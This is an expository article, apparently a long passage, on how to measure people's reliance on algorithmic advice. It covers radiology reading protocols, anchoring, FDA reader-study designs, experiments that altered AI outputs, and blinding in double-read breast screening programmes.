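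A single relative score can also hide which kind of error the reviewer catches. Suppose that 18 of the 20 wrong outputs the radiologist disputed were false alarms and two were missed cancers. She could score 0.60 by keeping her own judgment on 12 of the false alarms and deferring to the algorithm on both missed cancers. Calculating a separate score for each kind of error is safer, although each score then rests on fewer cases.

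### What experiments found with these measures

Raees and Papangelis found little consensus on which measures to use. Final accuracy was the most common, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments. Thirteen reported over-reliance, eight the switch fraction, and five accuracy after initial disagreement. For the radiologist, accuracy after initial disagreement would be 40 of 60, or 67%. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Results were also mixed on whether design changes improve reliance.

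Changes that lead people to adopt more of an AI's correct outputs often lead them to accept more of its wrong ones too. Casolin and colleagues showed some participants only the AI's prediction. Others also saw the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction (features), similar images from the AI's training data (examples), or both.

| Shown with the prediction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
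|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 89% | 7.2 |
| Features | 33% | 84% | 4.1 |
| Examples | 49% | 79% | 7.3 |
| Features and examples | 50% | 73% | 5.5 |

People who saw examples were more likely to adopt right answers, but also more likely to give up their own right answers for wrong ones. Their accuracy improved no more than that of people who saw only the prediction. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any kind of explanation improved reliance, and concluded that examples increased reliance on wrong advice. They note that Schemmer and colleagues earlier found higher relative AI reliance with feature explanations and no clear change in relative self-reliance. In the bird experiment, the group that saw feature explanations had the lowest relative AI reliance, so the benefit of these explanations may depend on the task.

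The same people can have very different scores depending on the algorithm. Von Felten and colleagues had all 46 participants use two models, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right on 30 patients and wrong on 30. Average relative AI reliance was 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the unbalanced one, while relative self-reliance was 0.58 and 0.75, respectively. Since both models made the same number of errors, the difference must come from which errors they made. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the constant dengue diagnoses and stopped following the model's advice even when it was right. A low score may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the reviewer.

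The switch fraction can be high whether or not switching is wise. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people were about 80% accurate alone. The switch fraction was highest when the AI made a direct recommendation, whether the AI was 90% or 65% accurate. Recommendations gave the best final accuracy with the 90% accurate AI. With the 65% accurate AI, the analyser tended to give better final accuracy than recommendations, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

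The number of outputs a reviewer sees also matters, as does whether they agree. *More Isn't Always Better* tested 348 people with advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Small panels improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger ones did not improve it further. People relied too much on panels with high consensus, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. The AIs were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers.

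Most of this evidence comes from people working outside their own field. Campagner and colleagues studied 330 medical practitioners, from trainees to specialists, who made more than 15,000 decisions on MRI scans, X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between the four studies. In the MRI study, the practitioners' attachment to their first answers limited how much the AI could help.

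## Telling anchoring from justified revision

The practitioners in the MRI study anchored on the first answers they recorded, which limited how much the AI could help them. A reviewer who sees the algorithm's output before looking at the case can anchor on that output instead and never move far from it.

In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) gave radiologists random information about whether the next mammogram was positive for cancer, then showed them the mammogram. The radiologists' estimates followed the random information rather than the evidence in the image. Without that information, the same radiologists detected cancer in the same mammograms very accurately. An algorithm's output is much better than random, so revising towards it is often sensible, but the experiment shows how completely a value seen first can override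 the evidence in the image.

*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a guide to errors in reading mammograms, describes the other kind of anchoring, in which a radiologist stays fixed on an initial diagnosis despite new, conflicting information. The anchor is often an earlier report by the same radiologist or a colleague. One example is a 43-year-old woman whose calcium deposits a radiologist judged benign in 2015. In 2020 a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly multiplied and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found cancer.

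Anchoring on the algorithm's output and anchoring on one's own first estimate pull the final answer in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital planner thinks an operation will last 90 minutes, the algorithm's output is 120, and the planner should ideally settle on 114. A planner who saw the 120 first and anchored on it might finish at 118, while one who wrote down 90 first and anchored on that might finish at 100. Hiding the output until the planner has answered may therefore replace one error with the other.

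### The argument from two judgments

A natural argument for recording both judgments has three premises:

1. The first judgment is what the reviewer would have decided unaided.
2. The output caused any change between the first judgment and the final one.
3. A change is justified if it matches the weight the output deserves.

If all three are true, a reviewer who moves further than the output deserves is giving it too much weight, and one who moves less is anchoring on the first judgment. But any of the three can be false, and researchers need a different design to deal with each.

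### Would the reviewer have decided the same alone?

People who know that they will get a second chance may put less effort into the first. Suppose a reviewer and an algorithm would each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, with independent errors. They would disagree on 18 cases, and each would be right on nine of them. Now suppose she rushes because she knows the algorithm's output is coming, and gets only 80 right. They disagree on 26 cases, and the algorithm is right on 18 of them. If she adopts those 18 outputs, the record will show that the algorithm corrected 18 of her mistakes, but she made nine of those only because she was expecting its output.

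Writing down an answer first could also make people more careful than usual. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, cite an argument by Green and Chen that making an unassisted prediction first encourages reflection, which could bring more relevant information to mind. In that case the first judgment is better than the reviewer's ordinary unaided work, and using it as the baseline understates how much the algorithm helps.

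To keep reviewers putting effort into their first judgments, an organisation can withhold the algorithm's output on a random share of cases without saying which, so that any first judgment might be final. To check whether this has worked, it needs some sessions in which reviewers know they won't see the output. If it assigns cases to the two kinds of session at random, and first judgments are less accurate when reviewers expect help, the difference estimates how much that expectation reduces accuracy.

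### Did the output cause the change?

People revise their answers on a second look even without advice. A planner who writes 90 minutes may then remember that the patient has had surgery before and change the figure to 100. If the algorithm's output was 120, the weight of advice is 0.33, even though the output had nothing to do with the change.

Such changes need not cancel out over many cases. If second thoughts tend to bring people closer to the truth, they will also tend to bring them closer to an accurate algorithm. The GPs who estimated bowel cancer risk reread each patient's description alongside the calculator's figure, so some of their average weight of 0.54 may have come from the rereading.

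A second-look control measures how much of the revision is due to the algorithm's output. One group gives a first judgment, sees the output and revises. Another group gives a first judgment, looks at the same case again for the same length of time, and revises without seeing any output. The researchers know what the algorithm would have recommended, so they can calculate a weight of advice for the second group as if its members had seen the recommendation. If that weight averages 0.10 and the weight for the group that saw the outputs averages 0.45, the outputs account for about 0.35.

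The subtraction also works for yes-or-no decisions. If reviewers switch to match the algorithm in 30 of 100 cases where they first disagreed with it, but in only 8 of 100 when its output is hidden, then seeing the output accounts for about 22 of the 30 switches, though the subtraction can't show which 22.

Asking the control group to look again can suggest that their first answers were wrong, which would make them change their minds too often. They might also get bored and retype their answers without looking. Researchers can reduce the first problem by telling all participants in advance that they will review every case twice.

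For each case, researchers should randomise which reviewers see the algorithm's output before judging and which see it after their first judgment. If every reviewer judges the cases first alone and later with the algorithm, practice and fatigue get mixed up with the effect of the output.

Randomising the order also helps measure the two anchors. Both groups finish with the same information, so without anchoring they should reach about the same final judgments. Suppose the planners who saw the output first average 117 minutes for an operation, while those who answered first average 105. The difference shows that at least one group is anchoring, but the ideal figure of 114 is needed to show that the first group ended three minutes too close to the output and the second group nine minutes too close to their own answers.

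Neither design deals with a reviewer who looks at a lung scan again because of the algorithm's mark, finds a nodule, and revises their judgment. The scan justifies the revision even though the algorithm's output caused it.

### Was the change justified?

The third premise is that a change can be judged by its size. But the average change can be the right size even when the changes in individual cases are wrong, as with the planner who relied heavily on the algorithm for unusual operations, where it was poor, and very little for routine ones.

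Guo and colleagues point out that following an algorithm's wrong output matters much less if the reviewer and the algorithm were about equally likely to be right than if the reviewer was far more likely to be right. Counting how often people followed wrong outputs treats the two mistakes as equal.

A more basic difficulty is that the size of a revision, even when it is right, doesn't show how the reviewer reached it. Suppose two loan officers, C and D, estimate the chance that an applicant will default. Each writes down 20%, sees the algorithm's output of 40% and settles on 30%. Officer C reopened the file, found a second loan she had missed, and recalculated. Officer D averaged the two numbers. Both have a weight of advice of 0.5, so if 0.5 is the ideal weight, both changes are acceptable under the third premise.

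If the coincidence continues for 50 files, an auditor could have every first and final judgment, know the ideal weight exactly, and still be unable to tell the officers apart.

The lender can separate them by altering some of the outputs without the officers' knowledge. For this file, their final judgments might be:

| Output shown | Officer C | Officer D |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the original) | 30% | 30% |
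| 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

Officer C reopens the file whenever the output differs from her own figure, and finds the same second loan each time. Officer D always lands halfway. Their behaviour can be summarised as:

response to the alteration = change in final judgment ÷ change in output

When the algorithm's output rises from 40% to 60%, D's final judgment rises by 10 points, a response of 0.5, and C's response is 0. If the lender chooses the files and the alterations at random, nothing in the files can explain a response to the alterations. In practice, one officer can't judge the same file afresh four times, so the lender would have to compare average judgments over many files, some with altered outputs and some without.

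The last row of the table shows that C also depends on the algorithm. When its output matches her first figure, she doesn't reopen the file, so she misses the loan. She bases her final judgment on the evidence, but the algorithm's output determines whether she looks for more.

D's habit may still be good policy, if the algorithm is normally as accurate as D and makes independent errors.

Altering outputs also changes how much weight a planner should give them. The algorithm's error variance was 25 and the planner's was 100, so the ideal weight on the algorithm was 0.8. If researchers shift 30% of its outputs by 20 minutes, up or down at random, its error variance rises to 145 and the ideal weight falls to 0.41. A planner who kept to 0.8 would be relying on the outputs about twice as much as they should, but only because the researchers had made the outputs less accurate. Shifting just 3%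 of outputs would leave the ideal weight at 0.73, but it would take 1,000 operations to collect 30 altered outputs.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, raises a related objection to the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. The system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is an algorithm's advice. The review concludes that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. A hospital that wanted its own figures could slip old scans with known diagnoses into the worklist, since it could hardly show false outputs for patients awaiting a result.

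Eye tracking is another way to tell C from D, because it records whether a reviewer looked at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that false-negative suggestions, which wrongly clear a mammogram with cancer, reduced radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of them never examined the evidence they needed to overrule the algorithm.

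Other differences in gaze are too small to be much use in judging an individual. A conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports that readers' fixations lasted 0.54 seconds on cases where the AI raised a false alarm and 0.56 seconds when they worked without AI. A long look also doesn't prove that the reader weighed what they saw.

### Altered outputs in both orders

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues altered AI outputs and showed them to radiologists both before and after the radiologists' own reading. The figures here come from a press report, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

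Six breast radiologists at one centre, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They read them in three phases at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI that recommended a category like those of the BI-RADS scale, and then with the category and a heatmap. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output.

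The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step, making them wrong but still plausible, and did not tell the radiologists. Six radiologists each read 60 altered mammograms, giving 360 altered readings in each phase with AI. In half of these, the radiologist saw the AI output first, and in the other half, only after making an initial read. The table shows how often the radiologists followed the altered output.

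| | Output first | Output second |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Category and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The study calls the cases in the first column automation bias. It calls the 61 cases in the second column, in which a radiologist gave up a correct first reading for the AI's wrong category, "anchoring-related revision bias". The second name is unfortunate because a radiologist anchored on her first reading, in the usual sense, would have kept it and been right.

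Without heatmaps, the two orders differ by only four readings, so giving their own answer first did little to protect these six radiologists from a wrong output. But the study is too small to show that the order makes no difference. Even if the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from radiologists following the output about 12 percentage points less often when it came second to about eight points more often. The real uncertainty is larger because only six people made all 360 readings.

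The two columns also count different things. The first can include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone, whereas the second leaves out anyone whose first reading was already wrong. If the radiologists working alone would have chosen the altered category on 5% of these mammograms and the correct one on 86% (about their unaided accuracy on the unaltered ones), the output would have caused about 56 of the 65 errors in the first column. Out of 155 readings that would otherwise have been correct, radiologists would have followed the wrong output in 36% when they saw it first and 39% when they saw it second. The two rates are still nearly equal, but the small advantage of answering first disappears.

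AuntMinnieEurope mentions no control in which radiologists took a second look without the AI's output, so it is unclear how many of the 61 changes the output caused. A radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring categories might choose the other one on a second look. If 10% of second looks produced a change, and half of those changes moved toward the AI's answer, nine of the 61 would have happened without the AI, leaving 52 (29%). The real figure could be higher or lower.

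The data may already contain part of the answer. Each radiologist read the mammograms without the AI in the first phase, then reread the output-second mammograms in the next phase before seeing the AI's category. Comparing those two readings would show how often a radiologist changes category without seeing any output. But the readings were at least a month apart, and radiologists may change their minds at a higher or lower rate within a minute.

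The raw counts suggest that heatmaps halved the number of wrong outputs that radiologists followed. The study's adjusted analysis shows a smaller reduction, with odds ratios of 0.56 when the output came first and 0.61 when it came second, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 from the raw counts.

There are also two reasons to doubt that the heatmaps caused the whole effect. The heatmap phase came last, after the radiologists had worked through the mammograms twice and used an AI that was wrong on at least 30% of them, so they may have learned to trust it less. Randomising the order of the phases would have dealt with this. The second reason is the way the researchers altered the AI's outputs. If they changed only the category and kept the original heatmap, the two would sometimes have contradicted each other, which could have revealed the alteration, whereas a real algorithm's heatmap is likely to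 fit its mistakes.

Other experiments found that explanations were little help against wrong outputs. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians given systematically biased predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study in which physicians saw either local explanations, which point to parts of the image being read, or global ones, which show how the AI decides in general. When the AI was wrong, physicians were 23.6% accurate with local explanations and 26.1% accurate with global ones. When it was right, they were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. Local explanations led physicians to trust the AI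 faster whether or not it was right.

The least experienced radiologists followed wrong categories in 41.7% of readings when they saw the algorithm's output first and 38.3% when they saw it second, compared with 30.0% and 28.3% for the most experienced. Each percentage comes from two people and 60 readings, so one unusual radiologist could account for much of the gap. Heatmaps cut the least experienced pair's output-first rate to 20.0%, the largest drop of any group. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced pair gave a biased answer on about one altered case in six.

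The study's 30% error rate is far above what a deployed system would produce, so Pesapane and colleagues present it as a demonstration that wrong advice sways radiologists and that this effect can be reduced. They suggest that a safer workflow may need radiologists to read unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's advice. Their results give stronger evidence that this record helps detect wrong changes than that it helps prevent them.

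### Estimating reliance without first judgments

Many workplaces will never ask for a first judgment on every case. Tejeda and colleagues developed a method for people who see the AI's output from the start and answer only once. It predicts how each person would have answered alone and counts agreement with the AI beyond the predicted level as reliance.

The test used 256 distorted photographs that people sorted into 16 categories, such as truck, clock and bear. In the main experiment, 60 people worked through four blocks, each with 48 photographs where the AI's suggestions were visible and 16 where they were not. The suggestions appeared as shading on the 16 category buttons, darker for more likely categories. Each person saw a random set of photographs without help, so every photograph had both aided and unaided answers, from different people.

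The unaided answers provide estimates of how able each person is and how hard each photograph is. Tejeda and colleagues combine them in an item-response model, a standard tool for analysing exams:

log of the odds of being right alone = photograph's discrimination × person's ability − photograph's difficulty

Discrimination is how sharply a photograph separates able people from less able ones. The next step concerns the aided answers. If the person's own answer would have matched the AI's suggestion, they are assumed to keep it. If it would have differed, they switch to the suggestion with some probability, which is the quantity that Tejeda and colleagues want to know. When the AI is right, this gives:

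chance of a right final answer = chance of being right alone + (1 − chance of being right alone) × switch probability

Suppose someone would get 60% of certain photographs right alone, and gets 84% right when the AI suggests the correct answer. In every 100 photographs, the person switches to the correct answer on 24 of the 40 they would have got wrong, so the switch probability is 0.6. Those 24 switches make up 29% of the 84 agreements. On harder photographs, where the same person would be right only 20% of the time alone, the same switch probability means that 71% of agreements are switches. An auditor who has no record of first judgments could use such estimates to decide which agreements to examine, but couldn't tell from them whether any particular agreement was a switch.

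The switch probability can vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. Of the three AIs, one was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The model estimates 36 switch probabilities for the average participant, and a set for each individual that relies partly on the group's estimates.

To check their estimates, Tejeda and colleagues had another 75 people give an answer for each photograph before seeing the AI's suggestion, and counted how often they switched. As estimated, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate. Some observed rates differed in size from the estimates, so the check supports the pattern better than it supports any particular estimate. Final accuracy was similar in the two experiments.

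The average participant's estimated strategy outperformed most randomly generated ones, ranking at the 97th percentile with the weakest AI, the 87th with the middle one and the 92nd with the best. Tejeda and colleagues suggest this is because most people are expert at recognising everyday objects and because participants learned the correct answer after every photograph.

The method still needs unaided answers, from each person on some photographs and from somebody on every photograph. It also rests on assumptions close to the first two premises above. It assumes people are equally careful with and without the AI. If they look less closely when suggestions are visible, the model overestimates how often they would have been right alone, and so misjudges how often they switched. It also assumes they form their own answer before considering the suggestion. If seeing the suggestion first changes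 what a person thinks they see, the model can't distinguish this from seeing a truck and deferring to "car", and counts both as switches.

The model also limits people to keeping their own answer or adopting the AI's. It leaves out cases like that of Officer C, who reopened the file and reached a third figure.

The assumption about mistakes is easier to test. Tejeda and colleagues assume that a person who is wrong when working alone is equally likely to pick any of the 15 other categories. But someone who fails to recognise a blurred truck is surely more likely to choose "car" than "cat", and the AI may well make the same mistake. Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time and chooses "car" half the time they are wrong, and the AI wrongly suggests "car". The person would have chosen "car" 20% of the time anyway, but the model assumes less than 3%. Because the model counts shared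 mistakes as reliance, it would estimate a switch probability of about 0.42 when the true value is 0.30. Tejeda and colleagues note that the model could be extended to allow for such preferences.

They also assume that people with the same level of skill will tend to give the same answer to the same photograph. This is reasonable for pictures of trucks, but less so for a radiologist who has read the patient's history or a loan officer who has spoken to the applicant, because their unaided answers depend on things that can't be predicted from their colleagues' answers.

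Later models relax some of this. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) predicts a person's unaided decision from the features of the case, so it can cover a case that nobody has judged alone. Its model starts with the range of ways a population weighs those features, then narrows that range for a particular person with each of that person's own first decisions. *Mix and Match* replaces the average decision maker with several types, each with its own way of relying on AI. Officers C and D would still fall into the same type, because their records are identical until someone alters an output.

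## Reading protocols in radiology

Tejeda and colleagues had to estimate what people would have answered alone, because participants in their main experiment answered only once for each photograph. In radiology, the reading protocol determines whether anyone needs such an estimate, because it sets who sees what and when. Suppose a mammogram shows a faint cluster of calcium deposits, and the software would mark it as suspicious.

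In the *second-reader protocol*, the radiologist answers before she sees the software's marks and can then revise her answer. This leaves a record of both judgments only if the system stores the first answer instead of overwriting it.

In *concurrent reading*, the algorithm's marks are visible from the start, so the reader records only one answer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that several studies found this quicker than the second-reader protocol and only minimally less accurate, which helps explain its appeal.

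The algorithm can also be *one of two independent readers*. Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram, and the software can replace one of them. The radiologist records her answer without seeing the output, and the software scores the mammogram separately. If either flags the cluster, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the software and one radiologist found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did.

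Under this protocol, every case has a human answer that the algorithm did not influence. But the radiologist never revises that answer, so the record can't show how she would respond to the algorithm's output. Any deference happens in the discussion, and an auditor can look for it only if someone writes down who argued what.

In the last protocol, an *alert after a negative reading*, the radiologist also reads unaided. The software alerts her only if she calls the mammogram normal and the software's score is very high. The alert shows her the suspicious region, and she must accept or reject the suggestion. The record can show that she gave up a correct "normal" because of a false alert, but not that she gave up a correct "suspicious", because the software never alerts her after a positive reading.

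| Protocol | When the reader sees the output | What the record can hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-reader | After answering, on every case | First and final judgments | What a second look without the output would have changed |
| Concurrent | At any time | Final judgment | First judgment |
| One of two independent readers | Only if a case goes to discussion | The reader's judgment, the output, the result of any discussion | How the reader would have revised |
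| Alert after a negative reading | After a negative answer, if the software's score is very high | First judgment, alert, response | Responses to the output on all other cases |

The term "second reader" can be confusing because it means the software in the second-reader protocol but the second person to read the image in double reading. That person may or may not know what the first reader decided. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, five radiologists and an AI system marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women, and four other radiologists reviewed the cases with the first reader's marks deliberately left in view. For half the cases, the reviewers also knew whether the marks came from a person or the AI. Such a study can test whether people treat marks differently when they know that software made them, but it doesn't record what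 the reviewers would have marked alone.

### Matching the study to the device

A company that wants to sell detection software in the United States usually has to show regulators that the software helps readers. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends that the order of reading in the company's study match the way clinicians will use the product. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover software that sorts cases by urgency.

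For software intended as a second reader, the FDA describes a *sequential design*. Each reader interprets the case without the software and then immediately sees its output, often in the same session. The study produces a first and a final judgment from every reader on every case.

For software intended for concurrent reading, the FDA describes a *crossover design*. Readers who have already recorded an answer without the software aren't reading concurrently, so the unaided reading has to happen in a separate session. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images, and asks for supporting data from anyone who wants a different gap.

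*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* used a crossover design in which six readers each interpreted half the cases with AI assistance and half without, then read the same cases a month later with the conditions swapped. The swap keeps practice and fatigue from biasing the comparison, because both conditions appear equally in both sessions.

Crossover studies also yield two answers to the same case, but they are a weaker guide to why an individual decision changed. If a radiologist calls a scan clear in March without the software and suspicious in April with it, the software may have influenced her, or she may have read the scan differently that day anyway.

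### Many readers, many cases

Both designs are usually *multi-reader, multi-case studies*, in which several people read the same set of images with and without the software. Suppose a company tested its product on one radiologist and 200 scans, and she found more cancers with it. She might be unusually good at using software, or the scans might happen to show the kind of lesion the software detects best. With many readers and cases, statisticians can estimate how much the result would vary with different people and images.

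In a *fully crossed* study, every reader reads every case, so ten readers reading 200 cases under two conditions produce 4,000 readings. The FDA notes that this design gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the alternative, a split-plot design, in which each reader may read only some of the images.

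These studies usually contain far more disease than a clinic would see. If a screening programme finds six cancers per 1,000 women, 200 ordinary mammograms would contain about one. Researchers therefore add cancer cases, and sometimes choose difficult ones. The FDA warns that readers may notice the extra disease and change how they read. Readers also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. A first judgment in such a study is independent of the software, but it may differ from the one the same radiologist would make in the clinic.

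Some sequential studies also have rules about how readers may change their first answers, and the FDA asks companies to justify these rules based on clinical practice. Under a rule that let readers add findings after seeing the software's marks but not delete any, the data would contain no case in which a radiologist dropped a correct finding because of the software.

### The dispute over the control

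Researchers measure how much the software helps by comparing aided readings with unaided ones. They disagree about whether readers should make the unaided readings moments before seeing the output, as in the sequential design, or in a separate session.

The main objection to the sequential design is that readers who expect help may report less in their first answers. The FDA calls this undercalling, which makes the software look more useful than it is. The FDA also points out that readers in a sequential study spend extra time on each case. If the product's instructions describe a different way of reading, some of the improvement may come from the second look.

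To address undercalling, the FDA suggests withholding the output on a random fraction of cases, chosen separately for each reader so that each case still has some readers who see the output. Measuring the effect of the extra time requires a different control, in which readers take a second look without the output.

The crossover design avoids both problems, but radiologists don't always give the same answer to the same image weeks apart, and this variation makes the software's effect harder to detect.

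Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, tested how much the choice matters using data from two studies that had collected both kinds of unaided reading. In one, three radiologists looked for lung nodules on 200 chest X-rays. In the other, 19 readers looked for polyps on colon CT scans of 100 patients.

Readers did slightly better unaided just before seeing the output than they did in a separate session, the opposite of what undercalling would produce. In the colon study, the share of patients with polyps whom the readers identified (sensitivity) was as follows:

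| Control | Unaided | With software | Gain (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | 46.6% | 52.1% | 5.5 | 1.5 to 9.7 |
| Just before the output | 48.7% | 52.1% | 3.4 | 1.5 to 5.4 |

Obuchowski and colleagues conclude that the estimated effect is similar with either design, and that the sequential design may save time and money. The claim of similarity seems fair if the question is whether the software helped, since both intervals exclude zero. But the gain is about 40% smaller with the sequential control, which would matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

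The result doesn't show that undercalling is harmless, either. Readers in the colon study did the separate unaided session first and the sequential session four weeks later, when they had more practice and had already seen every scan once. Practice could have improved their second unaided reading by more than undercalling worsened it. The chest study had only three radiologists, too few to detect differences of about a percentage point, so it can't settle the question.

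The sequential control gives a narrower interval because readers' unaided and aided scores are more closely correlated. In the colon study, the correlation was 0.94 when readers gave the two scores moments apart and 0.71 when they gave them in separate sessions. The first figure is higher partly because a reader's mood, attention and interpretation of the image hardly change in a few minutes, but readers may also stick to an answer they have just given. The high correlation makes the estimate of the average effect more precise, but researchers can't tell how much of it comes from readers anchoring on their first answers.

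More recent studies sometimes combine features of both designs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray without software and then with it. A month later they did the same with a different version. The researchers compared aided and unaided readings within each session to avoid differences between sessions. But by the second session, the radiologists had already seen the X-rays with software, even for their unaided readings, and the researchers did not control for this statistically. They also describe the software as a concurrent reader during the aided pass, but the radiologists had just answered alone, so the study can't show how they would have read with the output available from the start.

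### When the other reader is a person

Double reading allows a much larger test of independent first judgments, because some programmes hide the first reader's answer from the second (called blinding) and others don't.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a 2009 study of the Dutch programme, explains that second readers tried not to look at the first reader's opinion, but that full blinding was too complex at the time. The programme was switching to digital images, which would make blinding possible and automatically record each reader's score.

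Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared second readings made with and without access to the first radiologist's decision, using 87,487 mammograms taken in the south of the Netherlands between 2009 and 2011. The two arrangements alternated monthly. The programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next.

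| | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 83% | 76% |

The difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be due to chance, but the difference in the share of cancers found is less likely to be. Blinding also led to more false alarms, with about four more recalls and about one more cancer found per 1,000 women.

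A follow-up analysis of almost the same women shows how the second radiologist's behaviour changed when the first's answer was visible. With blinding, 830 of 1,452 recalls came from only one of the two radiologists, compared with 346 of 1,188 without it. In groups of nearly the same size, recalls on which both radiologists agreed therefore rose from 622 with blinding to 842 without it. The higher agreement was not a sign of better reading, because the radiologists found a smaller share of the cancers without blinding.

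Second radiologists seem to have more often endorsed a recall that the first had already made, which made no difference to the outcome because the programme would recall the woman anyway. They also seem to have been less willing to flag a mammogram that the first radiologist had passed. The first radiologist never sees the second's answer, so unless first radiologists changed their own habits, only a drop in these extra flags can explain why total recalls fell.

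Many programmes don't recall every woman whom one reader flags, but send disagreements to a third reader or a group to decide. Klompenhouwer and colleagues simulated this arbitration by asking a third radiologist to rule on the disagreements afterwards. According to the summary by Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 76% of cancers would have been found with blinding and 72.7% without. Arbitration would therefore have erased most of the gain from blinding, because the third radiologist dismissed some of the extra cancers that only one reader had spotted.

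Cooper and colleagues examined arbitration in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. When a centre used blinding, the software displayed "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. If the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time without blinding and 69.8% with it. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time with or without blinding.

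In England, second readers seem to have copied some of the first readers' recalls but none of their all-clears. Copied recalls usually went without arbitration, so women came back for tests that a third reader might have judged unnecessary. Without blinding, centres recalled 4.16% of women after arbitration and found cancer in 20.6% of those recalled. With blinding, they recalled 3.96% and found cancer in 22.1%. The overall cancer detection rate was almost the same.

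These differences are small, and blinding may not explain all of them. Only six of the 43 centres used both blinded and non-blinded reading, so the comparison is mostly between different centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although they could not see the second reader's decision in either case. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the centres may have differed in other ways, or that first readers behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision. The six mixed centres showed a similar effect on recalls, which is some reassurance that differences between centres do not fully explain it.

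### Alerts in German breast screening

The largest study of an alert after a negative reading is PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues ran within Germany's screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her. Radiologists could use their usual viewing software or a viewer made by Vara, one of the authors' employers.

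Vara's viewer tagged mammograms that looked clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net", set to trigger on about 1.5% of examinations. If a radiologist called one of those examinations unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The AI group contained every woman for whom at least one radiologist submitted a report with this viewer.

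| Step in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 |
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a negative reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

The radiologist had presumably already reported something suspicious in the 1,726 examinations where the safety net triggered but no alert appeared. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, so they neither ignored the software nor followed it automatically. The consensus conference then dismissed about half of the accepted alerts. Of the women it recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The alerts accounted for about one in eight of the cancers found in that group.

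Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be a slight overstatement. The alert means that one radiologist had passed the mammogram, but the other might have flagged it and sent the case to the consensus conference anyway. A few radiologists might also have spotted the cancer on a second look without an alert.

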